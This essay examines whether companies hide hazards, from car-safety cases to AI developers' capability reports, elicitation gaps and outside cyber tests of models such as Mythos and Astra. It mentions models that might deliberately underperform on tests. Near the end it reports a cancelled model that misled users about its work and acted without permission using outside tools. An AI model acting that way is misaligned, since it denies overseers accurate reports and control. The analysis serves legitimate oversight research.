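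Honda attributed the gap to data-entry mistakes, a computer program that dropped some claims, and too narrow a reading of what counted as a written claim. All of these could have happened without any intent to deceive. But Honda had known about omissions since 2011 and did not act on them until 2014. A company has little commercial reason to hurry to fix an error that makes its cars look safer, and an honest mistake can gradually become concealment if the company knows about it and leaves it uncorrected.

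In January 2015 Honda agreed to pay $70 million, half for failing to report death and injury claims and half for failing to report warranty claims and customer-service campaigns. Later that year Fiat Chrysler also agreed to pay $70 million for failing to report safety data. Two cases do not show how common such failures were.

### Daihatsu's tests and Cruise's crash report

Daihatsu, a Japanese carmaker owned by Toyota, tested its own cars and submitted the results to the government for approval. In April 2023, after a report from an employee, it announced that it had rigged side-impact tests for about 88,000 vehicles. An independent committee then found 174 cases of misconduct, dating back to 1989. They affected 64 models, some sold under other brands. In some tests, staff had set off the airbags with a timer instead of the sensor that would do so in a real crash.

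The falsification was deliberate, but it did not necessarily hide dangerous cars. The committee blamed extremely tight development schedules, which left staff no time to repeat a failed test. The Japanese government ran its own checks and found that most current models met the standards, though it withdrew approval for three. Many of the false reports therefore described cars that could have passed an honest test. The falsification still did harm because nobody could tell which cars those were until someone retested them.

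Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, did not tell federal regulators in its written reports that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck the pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise vehicle. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her as it tried to pull over.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency and then obtained the full video from Cruise. It suspended the company's permits three weeks after the crash. A law firm hired by Cruise and General Motors found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met regulators the day after the crash. Cruise tried to play the full video in some of these meetings, but a poor internet connection interfered, and its staff did not tell regulators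 what they might have missed. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and found no evidence of a plan to deceive.

That explanation might account for the meetings, but not the written reports. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty for incomplete reporting. It then admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and paid a further $500,000. These penalties were minor compared with the loss of its permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

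### Why exposed cases do not give a rate

The DuPont, Honda, Daihatsu and Cruise cases don't show whether most companies hide hazards or few do, because the share of offenders that get caught is unknown. The share of all companies that are exposed is the share that hide hazards multiplied by the share of those that investigators catch. Suppose 10 companies in 1,000 have been exposed. Then 1% of companies hide hazards if investigators catch every one that does, but 20% do if investigators catch only one in 20.

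Records that cover a whole group are more informative because they include the companies that nobody accused.

| Record | What exposed the gap | What the record covers |
|---|---|---|
| European chemical classifications | Rival companies' entries and official classes | All entries for the hazards compared |
| The 1991 audit | Low, capped penalties | Companies that volunteered |
| PFOA | Documents from a lawsuit | One company |
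| Antidepressant trials | Trial data in the FDA's files | All registered trials of 12 drugs |
| Missing trial results | A public register of trials | All trials found to be due |
| Honda | Public accusations and an outside audit | One company's claims over 11 years |
| Daihatsu | An employee's report | One company |
| Cruise | The full video and another agency | One crash |

Even the broad records do not give a general rate of concealment. The figures for milder chemical entries (3%), antidepressant trials without a journal article (31%) and trials without posted results (36%) measure different failures under rules of different strictness, and all three include cases with innocent explanations.

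Economists have estimated how much corporate fraud goes undetected. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) studied the former clients of Arthur Andersen, a large auditing firm that collapsed in 2002. These companies had to find new auditors and came under intense scrutiny, so the economists assumed that any fraud among them was very likely to come out. By comparing them with other companies, they estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light, and that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in a given year. Hazard reports may be more or less honest than financial ones, but a regulator could use the same method on them by closely examining a group of companies chosen for reasons unrelated to suspicion, ideally at random.

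Exposed cases also differ from hidden ones in that they tend to involve people who have already been harmed. Bilott obtained DuPont's documents because people near the plant had contaminated water and could sue, and Cruise's omission came out because a woman had been badly hurt on a public street. If a company understates a hazard before anyone has been harmed, there is no victim to sue and no injury for anyone to witness. An AI developer that understated a biological capability could therefore go undetected for years, unless an employee spoke up or an outsider had access to the test data.

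## AI developers' capability reports compared with outside evidence

An outside auditor could count the injury claims Honda had left out because Honda had them on file, but a dangerous capability that an AI developer's tests fail to bring out leaves no such record. Outsiders have instead repeated some tests under better conditions and checked whether published reports contain enough detail for readers to judge the rest. They found that some tests badly understated what a model could do and that reports often omit information readers need, but they did not find that any developer had invented a score.

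### How an accurate score can mislead

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the reasoning behind a capability test. Developers list the ways a model could cause harm, design harmless tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to do the stand-in tasks. If it fails, they infer that it lacks the dangerous capability. The inference holds only if the list covers every serious threat, if a model that fails the stand-in task would also fail the real one, and if the testers brought out everything the model can do.

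Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions when the danger is misuse by people. For example, testers can work with a version without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. They see no way to justify them currently for a model that acts on its own, since it might find a way to cause harm that nobody thought of or deliberately do badly on the test.

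Weak elicitation can lower a score in several ways at once. If a model has a probability p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each task in a hacking test. (The numbers are illustrative.)

| Test conditions | Expected score |
|---|---|
| All the tools, ten attempts at each task, no refusals | 65% |
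| All the tools, one attempt, no refusals | 10% |
| One attempt, without a tool that half the tasks require | 5% |
| The same, with a model that refuses four requests in five | 1% |

All four scores are accurate, but if the developer's threshold is 20%, only the tester in the first row will report a dangerous capability.

Whether to count several attempts depends on the threat, and a ten-attempt score is more realistic for cyberattacks than for biology. A hacker can let a program try again and can usually tell when it has broken in. Someone trying to grow a virus may lose weeks of work with each failure, and may not know which of ten pieces of advice is right.

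The format of the questions also matters. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on its model o3. OpenAI used a version of SecureBio's virology test in which the model had to pick one correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models on a harder version in which they had to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have hidden the improvement because both models had already reached the highest score it could usefully measure. SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method when OpenAI released the report, so OpenAI was not ignoring accepted practice.

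### Testing before and after safeguards

A developer can test a model before adding safeguards or in the form that customers will use. The earlier test measures the hazard, and the later one measures how much of it an ordinary user can reach. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organization FAR.AI, argues that developers should publish both results. Someone who steals the model or gets around its filters gains the capability that only the earlier test measures.

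FAR.AI's researchers gave models chemistry questions harmless enough for them to answer, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70% to 75% of the harmless questions correctly, so a test of knowledge alone would have rated them about equally hazardous. But GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, and o1 with fewer than 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, so a test of refusals alone would have rated it about as hazardous as o1, even though it had much less chemistry knowledge.

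Developers varied widely at the time in what they reported. OpenAI published results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models but did not define the term or report results with safeguards in place. Google published only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Alibaba did the same for Qwen-2.5, whose *weights* (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. Results with safeguards are least useful for a model like Qwen-2.5, because users can retrain it to stop refusing.

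### The 2025 analysis

In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, examined reports from spring 2025 and collected cases in which better elicitation or a different scoring rule had changed a result.

| Test | Original score | Later or outside score | Who obtained the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
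| Google DeepMind's test of AI research skill | About 0.15 | About 0.72 | Google DeepMind, after counting several attempts |
| One set of Meta's cyber tests | 5% | 100% | Other researchers, with better elicitation |
| Part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, for Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 (Anthropic) | 0.51 | METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models |

Stein-Perlman describes these examples as cherry-picked, so they show how large errors can be but not how large they usually are. Google DeepMind recalculated its own score upward, which a company trying to hide a capability would be unlikely to do. METR had published its higher score before Anthropic published the lower one, and Anthropic warned readers that the two were not directly comparable. Stein-Perlman thinks Meta was right that its model lacked dangerous cyber capabilities, but Meta's tests could not have supported that conclusion.

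Another criticism in the analysis is that developers did not explain how they got from scores to conclusions. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with biological threats. o3 matched or beat human experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, but OpenAI did not explain what result would have led it to conclude that the model could already give such help. OpenAI also ruled out dangerous cyber capabilities partly because its models did not do well enough on professional-level hacking challenges, although its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them without internet access.

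OpenAI's later figures strengthen this objection. In 2026 it used 31% as the threshold for GPT-6 Astra on what appears to be the same virology test that SecureBio gave to o1 and o3, both of which scored above 31%. OpenAI considers several tests together, so passing one would not have settled o3's rating. But if OpenAI had published a threshold in 2025, readers could have asked why o3's score did not count for more.

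Some results rested on very few tasks. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 solved one of three medium-difficulty challenges involving attacks on networks. A model able to solve half of such challenges would solve at most one of three about half the time, so this result is weak evidence that Claude Opus 4 lacked the skill.

Developers also changed how they used certain tests. Anthropic had planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in any of ten tries, because a 10% success rate can probably be improved easily. It later gave the model only one attempt at AI research tasks. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it warned that one biology test had become too easy to be useful for ruling out danger. In its report on Claude 4, it omitted the warning and said only that its models were below the threshold.

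Stein-Perlman (2025) added in a comment on the forum LessWrong that companies' test results probably had little effect on their decisions. OpenAI's delay of Astra the following year is a clear counterexample, though that model had reached the highest cyber rating.

### What developers did differently in 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, describes better practice among the leading developers in its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now record tests on "helpful-only" versions of their models, which are not trained to refuse requests. They also give models *scaffolding*, software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in stages. These changes address two of the main weaknesses in earlier tests.

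Progress outside those three companies is uneven. The Future of Life Institute found in its 2025 index that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for large-scale dangers. By 2026 Meta was doing more internal and external testing, but a reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's assessments, and Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and the Chinese developer Z.ai provided little to assess.

Astra's system card gives more detail, including thresholds, expert scores and results adjusted for refusals. OpenAI already accepts that Astra may be dangerous at the High level in biology, so tests that failed to bring out its full capability would no longer change that rating. They could still affect whether Astra is rated Critical, because it scored below all four Critical thresholds.

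Developers also replace tests that have become too easy, which makes scores from different years harder to compare. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 Instant and its August 2026 update for GPT-5.6 report how well the models avoid forbidden content in conversations that OpenAI chose because earlier models handled them badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. A reader who compared these rates with results from an older, easier test could wrongly conclude that the models had become less safe.

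Other weaknesses remain. According to the Future of Life Institute, no company ran a *human uplift trial* on the flagship models in the index. Such a trial compares people who use the model with people who don't, so it directly measures how much the model helps, which a question-and-answer test can only suggest. OpenAI disclosed that its model had been in broad use inside the company for some time before outside testers finished their work.

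The institute's reviewers also found that safety frameworks rarely give numerical thresholds, and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause at certain danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the panel described this as "moving the goalposts".

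Weakening a pledge leaves test scores unchanged and may make a developer more willing to report a high one, because crossing the threshold now commits the developer to less. But a weaker pledge also makes the report less useful to outsiders, who can no longer tell what the developer will do about a bad result.

### What STREAM asks for

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups.

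| Group | Examples of what a developer should report |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | Which scores would suggest or rule out danger, and whether the developer chose them before the test; a sample question |
| Construction and scoring | Number and type of questions; who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation | Exact model version; safeguards active during the test; tools, prompts and attempts |
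| Performance | Average or best score, margin of error and number of runs |
| Comparison | Human scores and how the researchers obtained them, or a reason for having none |
| Interpretation | What evidence would have changed the conclusion; how long staff had to study the results before release |

A report gets one point for fully meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. The information has to be in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for expert scores that appear only in the paper that introduced the test. If a detail is too hazardous to publish, the developer can still get credit by giving it to an independent body that confirms this in the report.

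STREAM covers only how tests are reported, so a developer could score well by describing a very poor test in full. The description would still be useful, because readers could see that the test was poor.

Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were all published before the standard existed. They chose these reports partly for their unusual detail. Two analysts scored most of the tests separately, resolved disagreements with the third author, and sent the results to the companies for comment.

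They found that 16 of the 23 criteria were each met, at least partly, by at least one report. But a report generally met far fewer for any single test. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test of laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a test of written answers about biological risks. The Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini 2.5 Pro report met at most 5 of 19.

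None of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria. They lacked sample questions, full details of elicitation and a concrete account of what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. These omissions matter more than a missing question count, because without this information a reader cannot tell whether a low score is due to the model's capabilities or to the way it was tested.

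Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. The experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did, so that comparison favors the model. Google's scores were accurate, but readers could not tell from the report that the model performed at about expert level.

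Reed and colleagues' figures cover spring 2025, and the team thought reports were becoming more detailed. Astra's card includes several items listed in STREAM, such as the number of questions, the expert average and the scoring rule.

### What the transparency indexes measure

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 kinds of information, including training data, energy use and risk tests. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers gathered the information for the other six. For its own index, the Future of Life Institute instead has experts grade the quality of safety practices.

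| | Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 13 | 9 |
| Basis of the score | 100 indicators of disclosure | 37 indicators of safety practice in six areas |
| Who scores | The research team, after contact with the companies | Seven outside experts, who choose their own weights |
| Overall result | Average of 41 out of 100 | No company above C+ |
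| Leading developers | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta in a middle group that averaged 36 | C+ for risk assessment at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind; D+ at Meta |

The average transparency score was 58 in 2024. Wan and colleagues have since changed the indicators and added companies, so the fall from that score does not exactly measure a change in behavior. But some companies did stop publishing information they used to disclose. The researchers also found that companies often published test results without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Such an overlap would raise a score and so could make a report overstate a capability.

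A high transparency score is not evidence that a company is candid about danger. IBM came first with 95 points, but many of the indicators concern matters such as data sources and computing power. The AI Safety Index is more relevant, but it relies more on opinion. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence development for now, which is a policy position, not a measure of honest reporting. The institute also acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. Neither index can therefore detect a misleading score in a well-documented report.

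Documentation for freely downloadable models is often less detailed. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. About three-quarters had some safety information, but it was often just general warnings, with no test method or observed failures. More popular models were no better documented than others. The earlier theory would predict this if users do not reward disclosure, although a count of safety-related words is a crude measure of documentation.

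### Do developers have much reason to mislead?

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers face "only weak incentives to mislead" in their reports on models they use internally, for example to write code or run research. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce the risks of such use. Charnock and colleagues reason that this leaves a written record, which regulators and others can use if a developer's safety claims later turn out to be incomplete or false.

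Some of the evidence supports the developers' reports. Google DeepMind corrected a score, which made its model look more dangerous, and OpenAI gave Astra its highest cyber rating despite considerable disadvantages to itself. None of the outside comparisons above revealed an invented result. Publishing false figures is also a serious risk for a large company, because many of its employees know the real ones.

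However, a written record deters only statements that someone can later prove false. "The model solved 5% of the tasks" remains true even if a better test would have produced 100%. The condition for an honest auditor in Gujarat, p × L > G, applies here too. When a developer understates a capability through weak elicitation, the chance of exposure, p, is small. The penalty, L, is probably small too, because the developer can defend its method as reasonable. For internal models, p is even smaller because outsiders cannot use them.

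Charnock and colleagues partly concede this. They write that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if nobody outside can check, and they call for stronger outside oversight. They also note that pressure to publish could discourage developers from examining their own practices closely, much as compulsory disclosure discourages testing in Polinsky and Shavell's model.

Four developers published pause pledges and later weakened them. They did so openly, so this was not deception, but it suggests that the prospect of criticism does not strongly constrain a company, even when its commitments are in writing.

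The weak-incentives claim is therefore plausible for outright lies but much less plausible for weak tests and omissions, which account for nearly all the problems in this record. Wan and colleagues' interpretation of their index may be closer to the truth. They suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from being highly transparent. Such a developer has little reason to pay for a more demanding test, even if it has no need to deceive anyone.

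### Telling the explanations apart

Errors that mostly favor the company are usually a reason for suspicion, as they were in the antidepressant trials, but they are a weaker reason in capability reports, where other observations would be more informative. Broken tools, too few attempts and badly formatted answers all lower a capability score, so a careless developer with no motive to deceive would also tend to understate its model's capabilities.

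| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate understatement | Better elicitation in tests used for marketing than in tests for danger; higher internal scores left unpublished | Equal effort on both; prompt upward corrections |
| Haste | The largest gaps follow the shortest testing periods | The same gaps when staff had plenty of time |
| Secrecy about hazards | Only hazardous details are missing, and an independent body has them | Harmless details are missing too |
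| Immature measurement | Independent testers with equal access also disagree with one another | They agree with one another but not with the developer |

There is some evidence for haste. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers usually write their reports on aggressive commercial schedules, with several teams under intense time pressure. But haste can be a choice, and a developer that keeps allowing too little time for tests for dangerous capabilities after outsiders have pointed out the consequences is responsible for the understatement, even if nobody intended any particular error.

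The need for secrecy explains only some omissions. A developer has good reason to withhold a test question about how to modify a pathogen, but that reason does not apply to the expert scores missing from Google's report, since OpenAI and Anthropic had published expert scores for versions of the same virology test. Some details of elicitation may be commercially valuable or help attackers. A developer could show that this was its only reason for withholding those details by giving them to an independent reviewer.

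Immature measurement is probably a large part of the explanation. The US standards agency NIST warns that common ways of reporting AI test results can rest on unstated assumptions or get the margin of error wrong. Guidance on elicitation is still being written. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), for example, advises testers to run elicitation experiments and debug tests as part of normal procedure.

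Ordinary benchmarks are a useful comparison because developers generally want high scores on them. EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards*, a collection of published results on general AI tests, finds that 78% of the results leave out at least one detail of how the tester ran the model. Poor documentation is evidently common even when there is no danger to hide, so an omission alone is weak evidence of motive.

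A rough calculation shows how much the type of evidence matters. Suppose that 20% of developers understate deliberately, and that 95% of those developers leave out details of elicitation, as do 80% of the others. After seeing such an omission, a reader should raise the estimate that a developer is understating deliberately only from 20% to

(0.2 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 23%.

Suppose that 60% of the deliberate group, but only 10% of the others, put visibly more effort into marketing tests than into danger tests. A reader who saw that gap in effort should raise the estimate to 60%. The percentages are invented, but the example shows why outsiders would learn more from comparing effort across tests than from counting omissions.

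Developers could make that comparison possible by publishing the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget for both kinds of test. They could also let outsiders retest older models under secure conditions, with the safeguards removed. A developer has less to lose from a bad result once it has replaced a model, and the outside score would show how much the original report had understated the model's capabilities.

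## Whether AI developers gain from declaring danger

The gaps in capability reports mostly made models look weaker than they were. Some critics suspect that developers instead exaggerate danger, because calling a model too dangerous to release makes it sound very powerful. We can check this suspicion against two cases from 2026 in which a developer declared a serious hazard and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) then tested the model.

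### The case that developers exaggerate

A model that is more dangerous can also be more useful, so a warning about its hacking ability can also advertise it. The warning brings free press coverage. Investors may take it as a sign that the company is ahead, which matters to OpenAI and Anthropic because both were preparing to list on the stock market, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A warning can also encourage rules that only large companies can afford to follow. If the harm never comes, the developer can say that its precautions worked. In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing possible misuse, then released it nine months later after seeing little sign of misuse.

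The argument became prominent in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organizations. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, summarizing the sales pitch as "We have built a bomb", followed by an offer of "a bomb shelter for $100 million". Altman suggested that fear was probably the most effective way to justify keeping AI under the control of a few companies.

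According to NewsX, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called the reaction to Mythos "BS from self-delusion" and argued that smaller, cheaper models could probably do much the same. The researcher Gary Marcus also thought Mythos was overhyped. In 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised the Trump administration on AI, had accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

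Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Sacks by pointing out that the company had supported exempting smaller firms from California's SB 53. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* says the company restricted the release of Mythos to give the people who defend important software a head start. OpenAI later took similar steps. In August it paused some work on its models, and Altman said the company had always promised to act if capabilities got ahead of safety. In September it limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

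LeCun and Altman made different accusations. LeCun thought the danger was largely imaginary, whereas Altman's joke about the bomb depends on the danger being real. Outside tests can show whether LeCun was right, but not whether Anthropic also welcomed the publicity.

### Mythos Preview under outside tests

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish AISI's 32-step network attack, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also made by Anthropic, completed six fewer steps on average than Mythos Preview.

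The test conditions favored the attacker. AISI told Mythos to attack and gave it access to a small, weakly defended network with no active defenders. Mythos was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether it could break into a well-defended system. Mythos failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial site, though it got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching the industrial ones.

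Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, argued that AI had been able to find software flaws for years. Mythos scored 83.1% on a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6, which Newport called "solid incremental progress more than a nightmarish leap". But a modest gain on single tasks can matter much more in an attack that requires several successes in a row. If an attack had five independent steps, each as hard as the average benchmark task, the chance of completing all five would be

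0.666^5 ≈ 13% for Opus 4.6 and 0.831^5 ≈ 40% for Mythos.

This only illustrates how quickly the difference can grow, because real steps depend on one another and vary in difficulty. AISI's measurements also suggest an unusually large advance. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos Preview "substantially exceeded" the trend the institute had estimated in February 2026, when it put the doubling time for cyber capabilities at 4.7 months.

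In AISI's comparison of the two models, as reported by gentic.news, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert challenges and Anthropic's Mythos scored 68.6%. GPT-5.5 completed the company-network attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos in three of ten, a difference that could easily be luck. Yet Anthropic had said that no existing safeguards were sufficient for Mythos, while OpenAI rated every model before Astra no higher than High. The scores alone cannot show whether Anthropic was too alarmed or OpenAI was too relaxed.

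AISI's results contradict the claim that the advance was imaginary. AISI did not test Anthropic's boldest claim, about thousands of flaws in widely used software, and its results don't address LeCun's point about small models.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

When OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026, the outside evidence was mixed. Irregular, the security company that tested the model before release, concluded that attackers could use it to pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to hardened systems, meaning those deliberately made difficult to attack. OpenAI relied partly on its own expert-led tests, in which Astra had compromised a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. A skeptic could reasonably have called the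 rating premature.

AISI published stronger support on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network that AISI spent five months building with the security firm SpecterOps. Constantin (2026) adds in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

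| | April test | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Defenses | Weak | Many recommended security practices |
| Deliberately planted way in | Yes | No |
| People defending the network | No | No |
| Results | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 runs; GPT-6 Astra: all 11 completed runs; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |
| Median time and cost of a success | Not applicable | GPT-6.2 Astra: 15.4 hours, $168; GPT-6 Astra: 42.6 hours, $429 |

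AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI intended. Even so, the institute said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had expected the network to withstand attack for much longer.

Twelve successes in twelve runs is also fairly strong statistical evidence. A model with a true success rate below 78% would succeed in all twelve less than about 5% of the time (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). But the result applies only to this network, and a real company may have staff who notice an intruder and respond.

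AISI's tests confirmed a hazard, but they did not measure what an ordinary user could do with the safeguards on. They also covered only part of the definition of Critical. Zero Energy is relevant to whether a model can carry out a whole attack on a hardened target from a general goal, but one simulated network cannot show that a model can break into "many" critical systems. OpenAI may have been cautious in September, but AISI's findings make it hard to argue that the rating was mainly hype.

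Both cases come from developers that let AISI test their models. A company that knew it was exaggerating would have good reason to refuse testing, so two confirmed warnings do not show that unchecked warnings are equally accurate.

### When holding a model back is a costly signal

A warning is easy to issue, so people often judge whether to believe it by what the developer gave up. A *costly signal* is an act that conveys information because a firm whose message was false would lose too much by doing it. Grossman's full warranty is an example, since a seller of unreliable goods would often have to pay compensation.

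Holding back a model looks like a similar sacrifice, but it has an important weakness as a signal of power. A weak model would have sold poorly anyway, so its developer loses little by withholding it. Suppose a strong model would earn 100 during the delay and a weak one 10, and that a reputation for having a dangerously powerful model is worth 30. Suppose also that outside testers would expose a weak model, which would cost its developer 40 in lost credibility. (The numbers are illustrative.)

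| | Strong, dangerous model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Sales lost by holding it back | −100 | −10 |
| Effect on reputation if nobody can check | +30 | +30 |
| Net result if nobody can check | −70 | +20 |
| Effect on reputation if outsiders test it | +30 | −40 |
| Net result if outsiders test it | −70 | −50 |

If nobody can check a developer's claim that its model is too dangerous to sell, only a developer with a weak model profits from making the claim, so investors should be suspicious of it. Outside tests remove that profit and also supply the evidence that a model is strong.

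The size of the sacrifice can still reveal something about the developer's motives, so it matters how much a real restriction cost. The developer of the strong model loses 70 even after the gain in reputation, so it will hold the model back only if it values avoiding the harm, or the lawsuits and regulation that might follow, at more than 70. If the lost sales were only 20, even a developer with no concern about harm would hold the model back for the publicity.

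### What the Mythos restriction cost

Anthropic apparently chose the restriction freely, since LLM Stats notes that the company's safety policy did not require it. Anthropic also gave the model to organizations well able to expose exaggerated claims about it, including Google and Microsoft, which sell competing AI, and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. A developer with a weak model would have taken a considerable risk by doing the same.

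How much revenue Anthropic gave up by not releasing the model generally is disputed. *Against Credulous AI Hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin as calling the decision "quite a costly one". Wiblin thought a general release would probably push Anthropic's annualized revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars. The essay objects that he gives no source for this figure and ignores the possibility that Anthropic was building excitement about a model that was not ready to sell, ahead of a stock listing.

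The delay was short. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class with added safeguards, on June 9. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes how quickly the company went from sharing such a model with only a handful of organizations to releasing one publicly. Nine weeks of lost sales could still be expensive, but withholding the model indefinitely would have cost far more.

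Anthropic may also have lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone. Quartz (2026) reports that Fable 5 was to leave the standard subscription plans two weeks after launch and return once supply caught up with demand. If capacity was as tight in April, Anthropic could not have made many of the sales it seemed to give up. It did earn some revenue from the restricted model, which it sold at five times the price of Opus 4.6.

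Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The credits probably cost it less than their face value, and they introduced potential customers to the product. The restriction was therefore a moderate sacrifice, which makes it weaker evidence of Anthropic's concern about harm than Wiblin suggests. The outside tests are better evidence than the restriction that the model was strong.

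*Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, became unavailable for a time, and that Anthropic restored access for some US organizations after the government lifted export controls. It is unclear how far Anthropic's own warnings contributed to the controls. But the episode fits poorly with the theory that developers declare danger to burden smaller rivals, because the controls burdened Anthropic itself.

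### What OpenAI's delays and the shelved model cost

OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra by several weeks, only partly because of its rating. A spokesperson told Fortune that OpenAI had paused everything after the Hugging Face break-in and then took extra time for safety. The company stopped certain training for two weeks and held back some larger training runs for longer, until August 28. These pauses slowed future models as well as Astra, which a publicity stunt would not have required.

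Pausing may also have benefited OpenAI by helping it keep researchers. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of them would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. Losing its best researchers can hurt a company more than a few weeks' delay.

In late September OpenAI cancelled the October release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was not reliable enough to release.

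When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it lost the chance to sell an improved model, but only until GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and two other models in the same month as the cancellation, so customers already had something new.

The reasons OpenAI gave for canceling its model make it less likely that the model was disappointing and the company blamed safety because "too risky" sounds better than "not good enough". A company looking for a flattering excuse would do better to claim that its model was too good at hacking than to admit that the model misled users. The faults OpenAI announced offer customers no benefit, so disclosing them did little to promote the company.

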